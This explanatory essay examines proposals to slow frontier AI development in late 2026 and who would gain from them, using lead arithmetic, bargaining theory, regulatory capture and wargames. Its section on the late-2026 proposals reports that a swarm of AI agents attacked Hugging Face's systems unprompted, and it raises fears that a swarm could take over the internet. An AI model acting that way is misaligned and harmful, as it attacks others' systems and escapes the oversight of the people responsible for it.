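# Who Gains Power When AI Development Is Slowed

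## What AI pacing restricts and who is affected

AI pacing means deliberately advancing the most capable AI models more slowly than their developers could, while people keep using existing systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for it in September 2026, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said he agreed. Both companies are frontier developers, which means they train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. That work requires compute, the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Current models also do a growing share of the work of building the next ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

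Almost any limit on AI development affects some actors more than others. A cap on chips most restricts the companies that own the most of them, and an American statute does not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Pacing can therefore change who is ahead as well as how fast everyone moves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, claimed that developers could keep their commercial advantage, and the United States its lead, under a coordinated slowdown. Whether he is right depends a good deal on which activity the limit restricts.

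### Pacing, pauses, bans and release delays

Pacing, as Amodei defines it, means that companies take the time to make each model safe and let outside assessors confirm that they have done so. He writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause stops development altogether, for a fixed period or until some condition is met. A ban has no end date and applies to a type of system, such as AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks.

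A release delay is much narrower, because it governs only when outsiders may use a finished model. Anthropic has held back the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A delay of this kind doesn't stop a company's own staff from using the model or building its successor with it, so frontier development can continue at full speed out of public view.

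Pacing becomes a pause in effect if a regulator makes further training conditional on safety measures that nobody yet knows how to provide. The industry also has no agreed test of what counts as "paced" development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, lists several candidates, including model capabilities and how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and developing new systems. Until companies agree on a test, any of them can say that it is pacing and nobody can show otherwise.

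### What a restriction can take hold of

Some restrictions limit the inputs to AI development. A cap on research compute would limit the share of its chips that a company could use for training and experiments, but the company could still run existing models for its customers. If a company used 60% of its chips for research and 40% for customers, a 30% cap would halve its research compute, and it could sell the freed capacity. No bill before Congress targets research compute that precisely. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. This would also limit compute, but less precisely, and companies would keep the data centres they have already built.

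A waiting period restricts a different input, the new model itself. For a set time, the company may not use it to improve later models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such a rule among its principles for legislation. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI reports that the proposed wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, that an agency could extend it, and that safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself, which Amodei admits is far shorter than he wants the law to require.

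A waiting period slows a company more when its models do more of its research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. If they are right, a waiting period would remove much of what now drives progress. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because Anthropic kept much of the evidence private for commercial reasons.

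Under a capability threshold, an agency sets a level of ability, attaches safety and security requirements to it, and blocks the training or deployment of any model that reaches the level without meeting them. Amodei prefers this to caps on compute, but he proposed no values. He suggested that a qualified body such as CAISI, the AI safety body within the US standards agency NIST, should choose them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that anyone could. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to tell reliably what dangers a model may come to pose (Common Dreams, 2026). An agency would then be approving models on evidence too weak to justify approval. The objection seems to apply to every kind of capability threshold, including those in bills much stricter than Amodei's proposal.

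 It applies, in other words, to any rule that turns on measuring what a model can do.

Mandatory testing may delay developers only for as long as the tests take, unless failing a test has consequences. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework went further. It proposed that qualified third parties test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that a government agency have the power to block or withdraw models that fail, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

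A country can use export controls to slow another country's AI development. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wants measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. He presents these controls as accompanying a slowdown at home, so that a rival does not simply use that time to catch up.

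### The proposals of late 2026

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps. Frontier companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

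Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators in the plan. Even that promise has been interpreted loosely. The newsletter thezvi reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. The other steps need partners, who were unwilling in September. Leicht and Singer noted that President Trump had shown no interest and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed the calls as fearmongering. When Amodei restated the plan in November, he described the global step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which would require Beijing to cooperate with a government that is trying to keep it behind.

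The November essay outlines a law with three principles in addition to the waiting period and the capability thresholds. Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, not just before release. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the models, and regulators could block them. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators, much as banks accept supervisors. Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules, and complying with the law would not shield a company from lawsuits.

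He says that such a law should apply only to frontier companies, but which companies it covers depends on the threshold. Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used in training) and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, includes the complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic uses the same compute threshold, although today's frontier models take about 10^27 FLOP, or 100 times as much. The June framework's revenue and spending test would still exempt most small firms, so the complaint holds only for a draft without such a test.

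Anthropic's lobbying record is a better-documented reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, pointed out that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. The November principles are much stricter, but they are not binding, and Amodei calls Anthropic's own measures, including a delay to its next model, experiments rather than permanent commitments. Within hours, OpenAI published a rival plan based on standards that companies would agree among themselves, with no specific role for government.

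In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies ask for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is more modest than the title suggests, because they are asking for the ability to slow down, chiefly ways to verify that others are slowing down too. Their signatures do not commit their employers to anything.

Trump and six technology executives, representing Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. In the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI. Business Standard's *US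 AI accord* pointed out that the accord has no common auditor or test method. It also has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

A bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and a review process in place. Their definition of superintelligence has changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their 23 September statement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed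 it across most domains. A model that only equalled people at many tasks would meet the earlier definition but not the later one. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity.

The bill would also restrict AI systems less capable than superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would prohibit "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans or modifying its own functions. Depending on how regulators interpret "deceive", the ban could cover models already in use, though Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. Companies that broke the law would face forced dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. These are by far the heaviest penalties proposed, but they are not law, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*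 (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing Congress.

None of these five texts legally obliges an American developer to slow down. The legally binding restrictions are aimed at other countries. Diario TI reported that new US rules on remote access to chips led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia.

### Who is affected, and how to measure it

The two states that matter most here are the United States, which leads, and China, which follows. The usual measure of the gap between them is the lead, the number of months by which China's best models trail America's. Amodei puts it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Other states have a stake without being in the race. For instance, Britain's AI Security Institute tests Anthropic's models, and a US rule stopped chip deliveries to buyers in Southeast Asia.

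The gaps among American firms are smaller, rarely more than a few months according to Amodei, so a short delay can change their order. Open-model developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. Rules on release affect these developers differently because nobody can recall published weights. Pacing also affects people whose position depends on access or office rather than on building models. They include insiders, who can use or make decisions about systems closed to the public; evaluators such as METR; and regulators, whether existing ones like CAISSI or the department that Sanders and Casar would create.

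An actor's relative standing is its position compared with others in capability, compute, market share, access to systems or authority over decisions. An evaluator with no product and few chips may still know more about an unreleased model than any rival company does, and a regulator can gain authority over a technology without being able to build it.

One rule can also strengthen an actor in one respect and weaken it in another. Suppose a leading company finishes a model on 1 January that is clearly better than anything on sale, but a release delay keeps it from outsiders until 1 April. Until then, the company has to sell its older model against a follower's newest one, and it may lose customers. Meanwhile, its engineers use the new model to build the next, and the follower has to wait until April to distill the new model's outputs, which it might otherwise have started doing in January.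 The leader's market share falls while its lead in capability grows. A 90-day waiting period before the company could use the model for research would have roughly the opposite effects, since the company could sell the model immediately and the follower could start learning from it.

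## Tools for predicting who gains from a restriction

Several fields offer methods for predicting whom a restriction on AI would favour. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how fast a lead would shrink. Political scientists have studied how states bargain when one of them is gaining power, and economists have studied why some firms welcome regulation that costs them money. Governments and research groups also use wargames to act out possible futures. AI may not satisfy the assumptions behind any of these methods, so the assumptions need to be checked as carefully as the results.

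### The arithmetic of leads

Suppose a leader is 7 months ahead and then works at half speed for a year, while the follower keeps its pace. If the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader, it makes 12 months of progress while the leader makes 6, and the lead shrinks to 1 month. In practice, followers also benefit from drafting, which means advancing with less effort because a leader went first. A follower can read the leader's papers, hire its former staff or train on its models' outputs. When the leader slows down, the follower has less to draw on and slows down a little too.

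To put this in a formula, let L be the lead at the start, in months of progress at the pace that both developers kept before the slowdown. The leader slows to a fraction s of that pace for T months, so it advances by sT. Let d be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's. That share slows down with the leader and contributes dsT, while the rest continues at full speed and contributes (1 − d)T. The new lead is the old one plus the leader's progress minus the follower's:

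L + sT − (1 − d)T − dsT = L − (1 − d)(1 − s)T

With L = 7, s = 0.5 and T = 12, the slowdown sets the leader back 6 months if d is 0 but only 3 months if d is 0.5. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any country.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader (d) | Lead after a year, in months of progress | Lead after a year, by the calendar | Time until the lead is gone |
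|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 2 months | 14 months |
| 0.25 | 2.5 months | 5 months | about 19 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 8 months | 28 months |
| 1 | 7 months | 13 months | never |

The third column matters because people usually quote a lead in calendar time, as the number of months since the leader's models were as good as the follower's are now. This measure agrees with the gap in capability when the pace is steady, but the two can differ during a slowdown. With d at 0.5, the leader takes twice as long to make the same progress, so the follower appears to have dropped from 7 months behind to 8, although it has closed almost half of the gap in capability. A government that watched only the calendar figure could fail to notice that its slowdown was shrinking the lead.

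The formula also assumes that nothing holds the follower back. If export controls cut the pace of the follower's independent progress to a fraction f of what it was, the leader loses (1 − d)(f − s)T instead. With d at 0 and f at 0.75, the leader loses 3 months of its lead and keeps 4, the same result as with no controls and d at 0.5. Amodei's combination of a domestic slowdown and chip controls therefore works only if the controls take effect during the slowdown, and they might not affect a follower with a large stock of chips for a while.

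Compounding progress is the biggest problem for the formula. Suppose AI takes over more and more of the follower's research, so that the follower's speed rises steadily over the year to twice its old pace. The follower then makes 18 months of progress rather than 12. With d at 0, the leader ends the year 5 months behind instead of 1 month ahead. If the leader's reduced speed also doubles over the year, the leader still ends up 2 months behind. A waiting period that binds only the leader is especially risky because it restricts the activity that makes progress compound.

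The value of d can also change during the slowdown. A follower may keep learning from models the leader released before it. If the follower draws on work that is 7 months old, the slowdown affects it only in the last 5 months of the year, and a d of 0.5 then leaves a lead of 2.25 months rather than 4. The leader may also stop publishing, which forces the follower to do more of its own research. Once the follower catches up, it has nobody to copy, so the formula no longer applies. Researchers can't observe d directly and have to infer China's value from other evidence.

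### Bargaining when power is shifting

The arithmetic leaves out how governments respond to a slowdown. A government that sees its lead shrinking can abandon the agreement, tighten export controls or, in the extreme case, use force. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. He found two answers that don't require anyone to be irrational.

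One is private information, which here means what states know about their own strength and have reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance. Japan would have preferred a compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win. AI developers face a similar difficulty if they can prove what their models can do only by revealing how they built them.

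The other answer, the commitment problem, matters more for pacing. It arises when a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. In Fearon's model, a rising state A and a declining state B divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. In each period, A makes a demand, and B accepts it or goes to war. A's probability of winning a war is p₁ now and rises to p₂ from the next period on. The winner takes everything from then on. War costs B c_B. Both states value a payoff in the next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff today.

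From the second period on, A demands as much as B will give up without fighting, which is p₂ + c_B(1 − δ). B can foresee this. The most that A can do to buy peace is to let B have everything in the first period. Even so, B does better by attacking at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.6, δ is 0.9 and war reduces B's payoff by 1. The left side is 0.54 − 0.3 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks. If B accepts, it gets 1 in the first period and 0.3 in each later one, which is worth 3.7 today. If it fights now, it has a 70% chance of keeping everything, which is worth 7, or 6 after subtracting the loss from war.

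As Fearon stresses, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, rather than a later attack by A. Neither state has misjudged the other. A would gladly promise to demand less, but nobody could hold it to the promise. One solution is for A to give up some of its new strength in advance. European powers did something similar when they acquired territory and let their rivals make compensating gains. In an AI agreement, the equivalent might be a transfer of chips or a limit on the rising side's data centres.

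Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism also explains some coups, civil wars and surprise attacks. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. If war destroys a share w of what they are dividing, and both care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side fights when its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than w/(1 − w). If war destroys 20%, the threshold is 0.25, so the shift of 0.3 in the example above would still lead to war. At 25%, the threshold is 0.33 and the two sides could settle.

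Which country is the declining side depends on who slows down. If the United States slows down and China does not, the United States is declining and has a reason to leave the agreement while it is still ahead. If nobody slows down and an American company is about to build a superintelligence, China is declining. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the second case and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Pacing could therefore reduce one commitment problem and create another. A limit that slowed both countries at similar rates would avoid most of both problems, provided that each could see that the other was complying.

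States sometimes bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. In later work, Fearon found that states can hand over such things peacefully if each small concession changes their odds of winning a war only slightly. Bargaining can break down when one more concession would change those odds a great deal, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell added that if war destroys a fixed share of the prize, the change has to be fairly large to guarantee a war. Chips seem to fit the gradual case, since a country can give them up a few thousand at a time, but a model that can build its own successors may be more like the mountain pass.

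These models treat each state as a single decision-maker, which is a strong assumption when companies own the technology. They are also more useful for identifying risks than for predicting events. Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

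An agreement can also fail without any threat of war, because one side would gain more from it than the other. Joseph Grieco made this argument in 1988 in defense of realism, which sees states as rivals with no authority above them. He proposed that a state values a deal at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much it minds the gap. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, works through a case in which a state would gain 25 and its partner 60. The state accepts if k is 0.7, since the deal is then worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, but refuses if k is 0.8, since the value drops to −3.

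Lieshout meant the example as a criticism of Grieco, who had also claimed that states turn down deals that favour their partners, because Grieco's own formula here leads the state to accept one. His other objection, that Grieco left out what happens if there is no deal, seems more relevant to AI. A state will join an alliance that benefits its partner more than itself if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. By the same reasoning, a government that believed uncontrolled AI could destroy it might agree to give up a lead it would otherwise defend.

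Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more of them. One reason is that a state that gains less than its partner can still move ahead of other competitors. If A gains 3 from a deal and B gains 4, A falls 1 behind B but moves 3 ahead of competitors C and D, which gain nothing. In Powell's 1991 model, states care only about their own payoffs, but a partner may be able to use its relative gain to attack them. When war is too costly to be a real option, unequal gains don't prevent cooperation.

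According to the abstract of Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco rejected Snidal's model, arguing that its assumptions avoided the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was more constructive but incomplete, because states have reasons to worry about relative gains that it leaves out. Students still learn the subject as a contest between "absolute" and "relative" gains, a framing that *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) criticises. For AI, at least, it's more useful to ask how many serious competitors there are and whether a lead in capability lets a state coerce the others. The United States and China are close to the two-player case, in which cooperation is hardest. It is much less clear whether a lead of a few months would let either coerce the other.

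### Who profits from regulation

Within a country, companies can influence the rules that bind them. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He relied on Mancur Olson's observation that small groups organise more easily than large ones (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a rule costs 200 million consumers $2 each and brings four companies $100 million each. Each side has $400 million at stake, but no consumer would spend more than $2 fighting the rule, while each company could spend millions defending it.

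This became known as the theory of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used that phrase in the article. Many readers now think he overstated his case. Another essay in ProMarket, written fifty years after the article, lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, defends a milder version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule can make products safer and still reduce competition, as drug approval and bank regulation may have done.

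In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit from a burden that falls on it too, as long as it falls more heavily on its competitors. Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to the leading firm's costs and $3 per unit to its rivals' costs, and the market price rises by $2. The leader then earns $1 more per unit, so it comes out ahead unless the higher price drives away too many customers.

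A fixed cost, by contrast, takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If every AI developer had to pay $20 million a year for a safety audit, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit. A company with $100 million would spend 20%, which could be enough to put it out of business. The large company would gain nothing until the small one closed. Even then, if it earned a 60% margin on the sales it took over, it would need to win a third of the small company's sales to recover the cost of its own audit.

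Exemptions can change who gains. Anthropic's June framework would exempt the smaller company here unless its research budget were very large. The audit would then burden large companies slightly and this competitor not at all. The heaviest relative burden would fall on companies just above the revenue threshold, for which $20 million is about 4% of revenue. A restriction on speed, by contrast, most limits the companies able to move fastest. An expensive audit therefore tends to favour large companies, while a cap on research compute could favour small ones, though companies might describe both as safety measures.

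Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", from a 1983 article, refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had the money. Yandle's idea helps explain why, among several ways to reduce a danger, the one that also enriches somebody is more likely to become law.

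The bootleggers-and-Baptists idea is easy to misuse against AI companies. Anthropic might profit from a rule, but that doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary or that Anthropic supports it for the profit. A company can also be both bootlegger and Baptist, profiting from a rule it sincerely believes in. Its behaviour is better evidence than its presumed motives, especially when safety and profit conflict. A company that supports strict testing but lobbies to exempt its own internal models looks more like a bootlegger than one that accepts the tests for all its models.

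### Scenario exercises and wargames

None of these methods deals well with people who do something unexpected. A scenario exercise describes a possible future step by step. In a wargame, people play governments, companies or other actors and make decisions in turn, while umpires decide what follows. The AI Futures Project ran such games while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*.

A game about pacing might start with the slowdown in the table above. One team plays the White House, one plays Beijing, two play American companies and one plays an evaluator. In the first round, the American companies agree to half speed for a year. In the second, Beijing offers to slow down too if Washington relaxes its chip controls, and one company asks for an exemption for military work. The White House team then discovers it must answer both requests before anyone has decided who may grant exemptions. A planner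 working alone could easily have missed this problem. Players also learn how the situation looks to other teams, and which decisions they would have to make with too little information.

The Japanese navy's rehearsals for the Battle of Midway in 1942 show that a war game can reveal a real danger, but that a senior officer who won't accept the result can change it. According to Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two officers who later wrote a history of the battle, American bombers caught the Japanese carriers during one game and the umpire ruled that two had sunk. The admiral in charge then reduced the number of hits, so that only one counted as sunk. A month later, the Americans sank four Japanese carriers in the real battle.

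Wargame outcomes are weak evidence about what will happen. Suppose the follower overtakes the leader in 7 games out of 10. Even if the games were independent random trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. But they are not independent, because the same designers wrote the rules for all ten. If those rules assume that the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's, players will keep finding that slowdowns are dangerous, and running more games will not test the assumption. Players also risk nothing by being bold, and a researcher playing China's president may behave very differently from him.

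Adding detail to a written scenario also makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. Scenarios and games are best used to find possibilities that deserve analysis by other means.

### Five questions about any limit

Together, these methods suggest five questions about a proposed limit: whom it binds, whom it exempts, who keeps what already exists, who verifies compliance, and who decides when it ends.

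A limit shrinks a lead only to the extent that it slows the leader more than the follower. The developers it slows in practice may differ from those its text covers. For example, an American rule also slows Chinese laboratories if they depend on American progress.

Exemptions need the same attention, because companies often have the most influence over them. Exempting safety work from a waiting period is reasonable, but much research that makes models more reliable also makes them more capable. A company that could classify its own projects would therefore have considerable control over how much the rule slowed it down.

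Restrictions on new things tend to protect the owners of existing ones. A moratorium on data centres makes the existing ones more valuable, and a ban on training new models would do the same for models already in use. The naval and nuclear treaties of the twentieth century raised a similar question about whether limits favoured countries that already had fleets and arsenals.

Neither side will slow down for long if it suspects the other of cheating, so a bargain can't last without verification. Evaluators who see every company's unreleased models also learn who is really ahead, so companies will care who employs the evaluators and where they go to work next.

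Finally, somebody has to decide when the limit ends, and a short extension can matter more than the original terms. In the example with a 7-month lead and no dependence, a year at half speed leaves the leader 1 month ahead, and three more months would put it half a month behind. An agency that could extend the limit on its own would be deciding which country leads, and the leader would have a strong reason to withdraw before the agency decided.

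## The case that rival states gain

A common objection to slowing down AI is that China would not slow down. American companies would stop to test their models, Chinese companies would keep working, and the United States would lose a lead it might never recover. President Trump gives this as a reason for rejecting a slowdown. Amodei accepts most of this reasoning but still wants to slow down.

### Why losing a short lead could matter so much

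The argument depends on four claims: the American lead is short, China will not match a slowdown, a small lead may grow once AI does much of the research, and a country that loses the lead will suffer for a long time.

There is good evidence that America's lead over China is short. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six and a half months behind America's across dozens of tests. The gap is smaller in some areas. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). By November, a Moonshot model was only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of cyber capabilities, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Single tests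 can make China look closer than it is, because a follower may catch up in coding while trailing elsewhere. Still, the United States could plausibly lose first place in several fields if it delayed by half a year.

China also seems unlikely to agree to slow down. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at Trivium, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, China could regulate AI strictly at home and still refuse any limit on how fast its companies advance. Even if Beijing signed such a limit, inspectors would have trouble checking it, because a data centre training a new model can look much like one serving customers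 from the outside.

So far, this shows only that China might catch up. The argument becomes more alarming if AI takes over AI research, because a lead of the same number of months would then represent more and more progress. Suppose research in both countries doubles in speed every six months, and China stays three months behind. Today, that gap would equal about 2.5 months of work at today's speed. In two years, with research running 16 times as fast, it would equal about 40 months of work at today's speed. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei raised the possibility that a temporary lead could become durable once AI helps to build better AI. Nobody knows whether research can keep speeding up like this, since a shortage of chips may hold it back. But a government that believed such a speedup was possible would be especially afraid of slowing down just before it began.

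A durable lead could have military uses. In the Wall Street Journal, Amodei (2025) and a co-author predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be able to do work that takes people months or years, such as designing new weapons. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies need to lead so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* describes the paper's unfavourable scenario for 2028, in which authoritarian governments shape those rules instead and the best models make automated repression possible. The economic risk is that companies around the world would build their products on Chinese models and find it expensive to switch back.

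This last claim is the least well supported of the four. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. A better drone design is of little use to a country that can't produce the drones. One possible answer is that progress might compound until AI is powerful enough to outweigh everything else. Bauschard then asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control AI that powerful.

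### "Do not slow" and "slow only within the lead"

Trump holds the strongest version of the view. When a reporter asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also wrote on Truth Social that China would benefit most from an American slowdown and that more guardrails could undermine the American lead (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware'*). He did not explain in either statement what winning would mean.

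The best-known slogan for this case is "every month counts". David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said it in June, arguing that the United States was only six to nine months ahead. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he was arguing against "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Amodei had not yet published his proposal at the time.

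Sacks responded to that proposal by telling OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down voluntarily, since they were setting the frontier, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. The next day he warned that China would race ahead if "we just pause all development", as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported. If every month counts, a month that the leading companies give up voluntarily sets the country back as much as a month that a regulator takes from them. Sacks therefore seems to object more to government control than to slower progress, though he may also see a difference between two companies slowing down and everyone stopping.

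He has also kept the same conclusion while changing his estimate of the lead. He earlier said China was "maybe" three to six months behind, according to Reuters' *China nearly on par with US in AI, Trump official warns*. 80,000 Hours points out that he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while he was in the White House. That push is hard to reconcile with a race in which every month counts, although Nvidia's chief executive argues that such sales keep Chinese developers using American technology.

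Amodei's claim is narrower. In a passage that Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, later criticised, he wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". On this view, the lead gives democracies time to work on safety, and he wants export controls to extend it.

Amodei and Trump agree that the lead is valuable and that falling behind would be dangerous. They disagree about whether the United States should give up any of it. To conclude that the country should not slow down at all, Trump must also assume that a month of lead is always worth more than the safety gained from a month of delay. Amodei rejects this assumption. If a three-month lead protects the United States nearly as well as a seven-month one, it would lose little protection by giving up four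 months, and it should do so if uncontrolled AI is dangerous enough. People can therefore disagree about the value of the lead, the value of the delay, or both. Sacks has mainly disputed the value of the delay, saying in June that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe.

Amodei writes that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but a lead of 6 to 12 months may not provide that much time. The United States could gain at most about a year before China drew level if China's progress didn't depend on America's, or twice that if half of it did. Gaining a full two years would therefore require substantial Chinese dependence on American progress, effective export controls or Chinese cooperation.

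### Qian's reply to the fear of China

When Qian visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead first and would then be more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the measured gap no longer settles the matter, because people also weigh other supposed Chinese strengths. She examines six of them: talent, electricity, data, commercialisation, open models and adoption. In her view, some are exaggerated and others would do little to help China take the lead during a slowdown.

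The prominent researchers who have returned to China from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, are exceptions, according to Qian. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese talent made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. DeepSeek, perhaps the best-known Chinese AI company, had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of those at American ones.

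China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. More importantly, training a model also requires chips. Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips at a tolerable cost. Qian accepts that this helps, but argues that the shortage of advanced chips and memory would still keep China from turning spare power into a lead.

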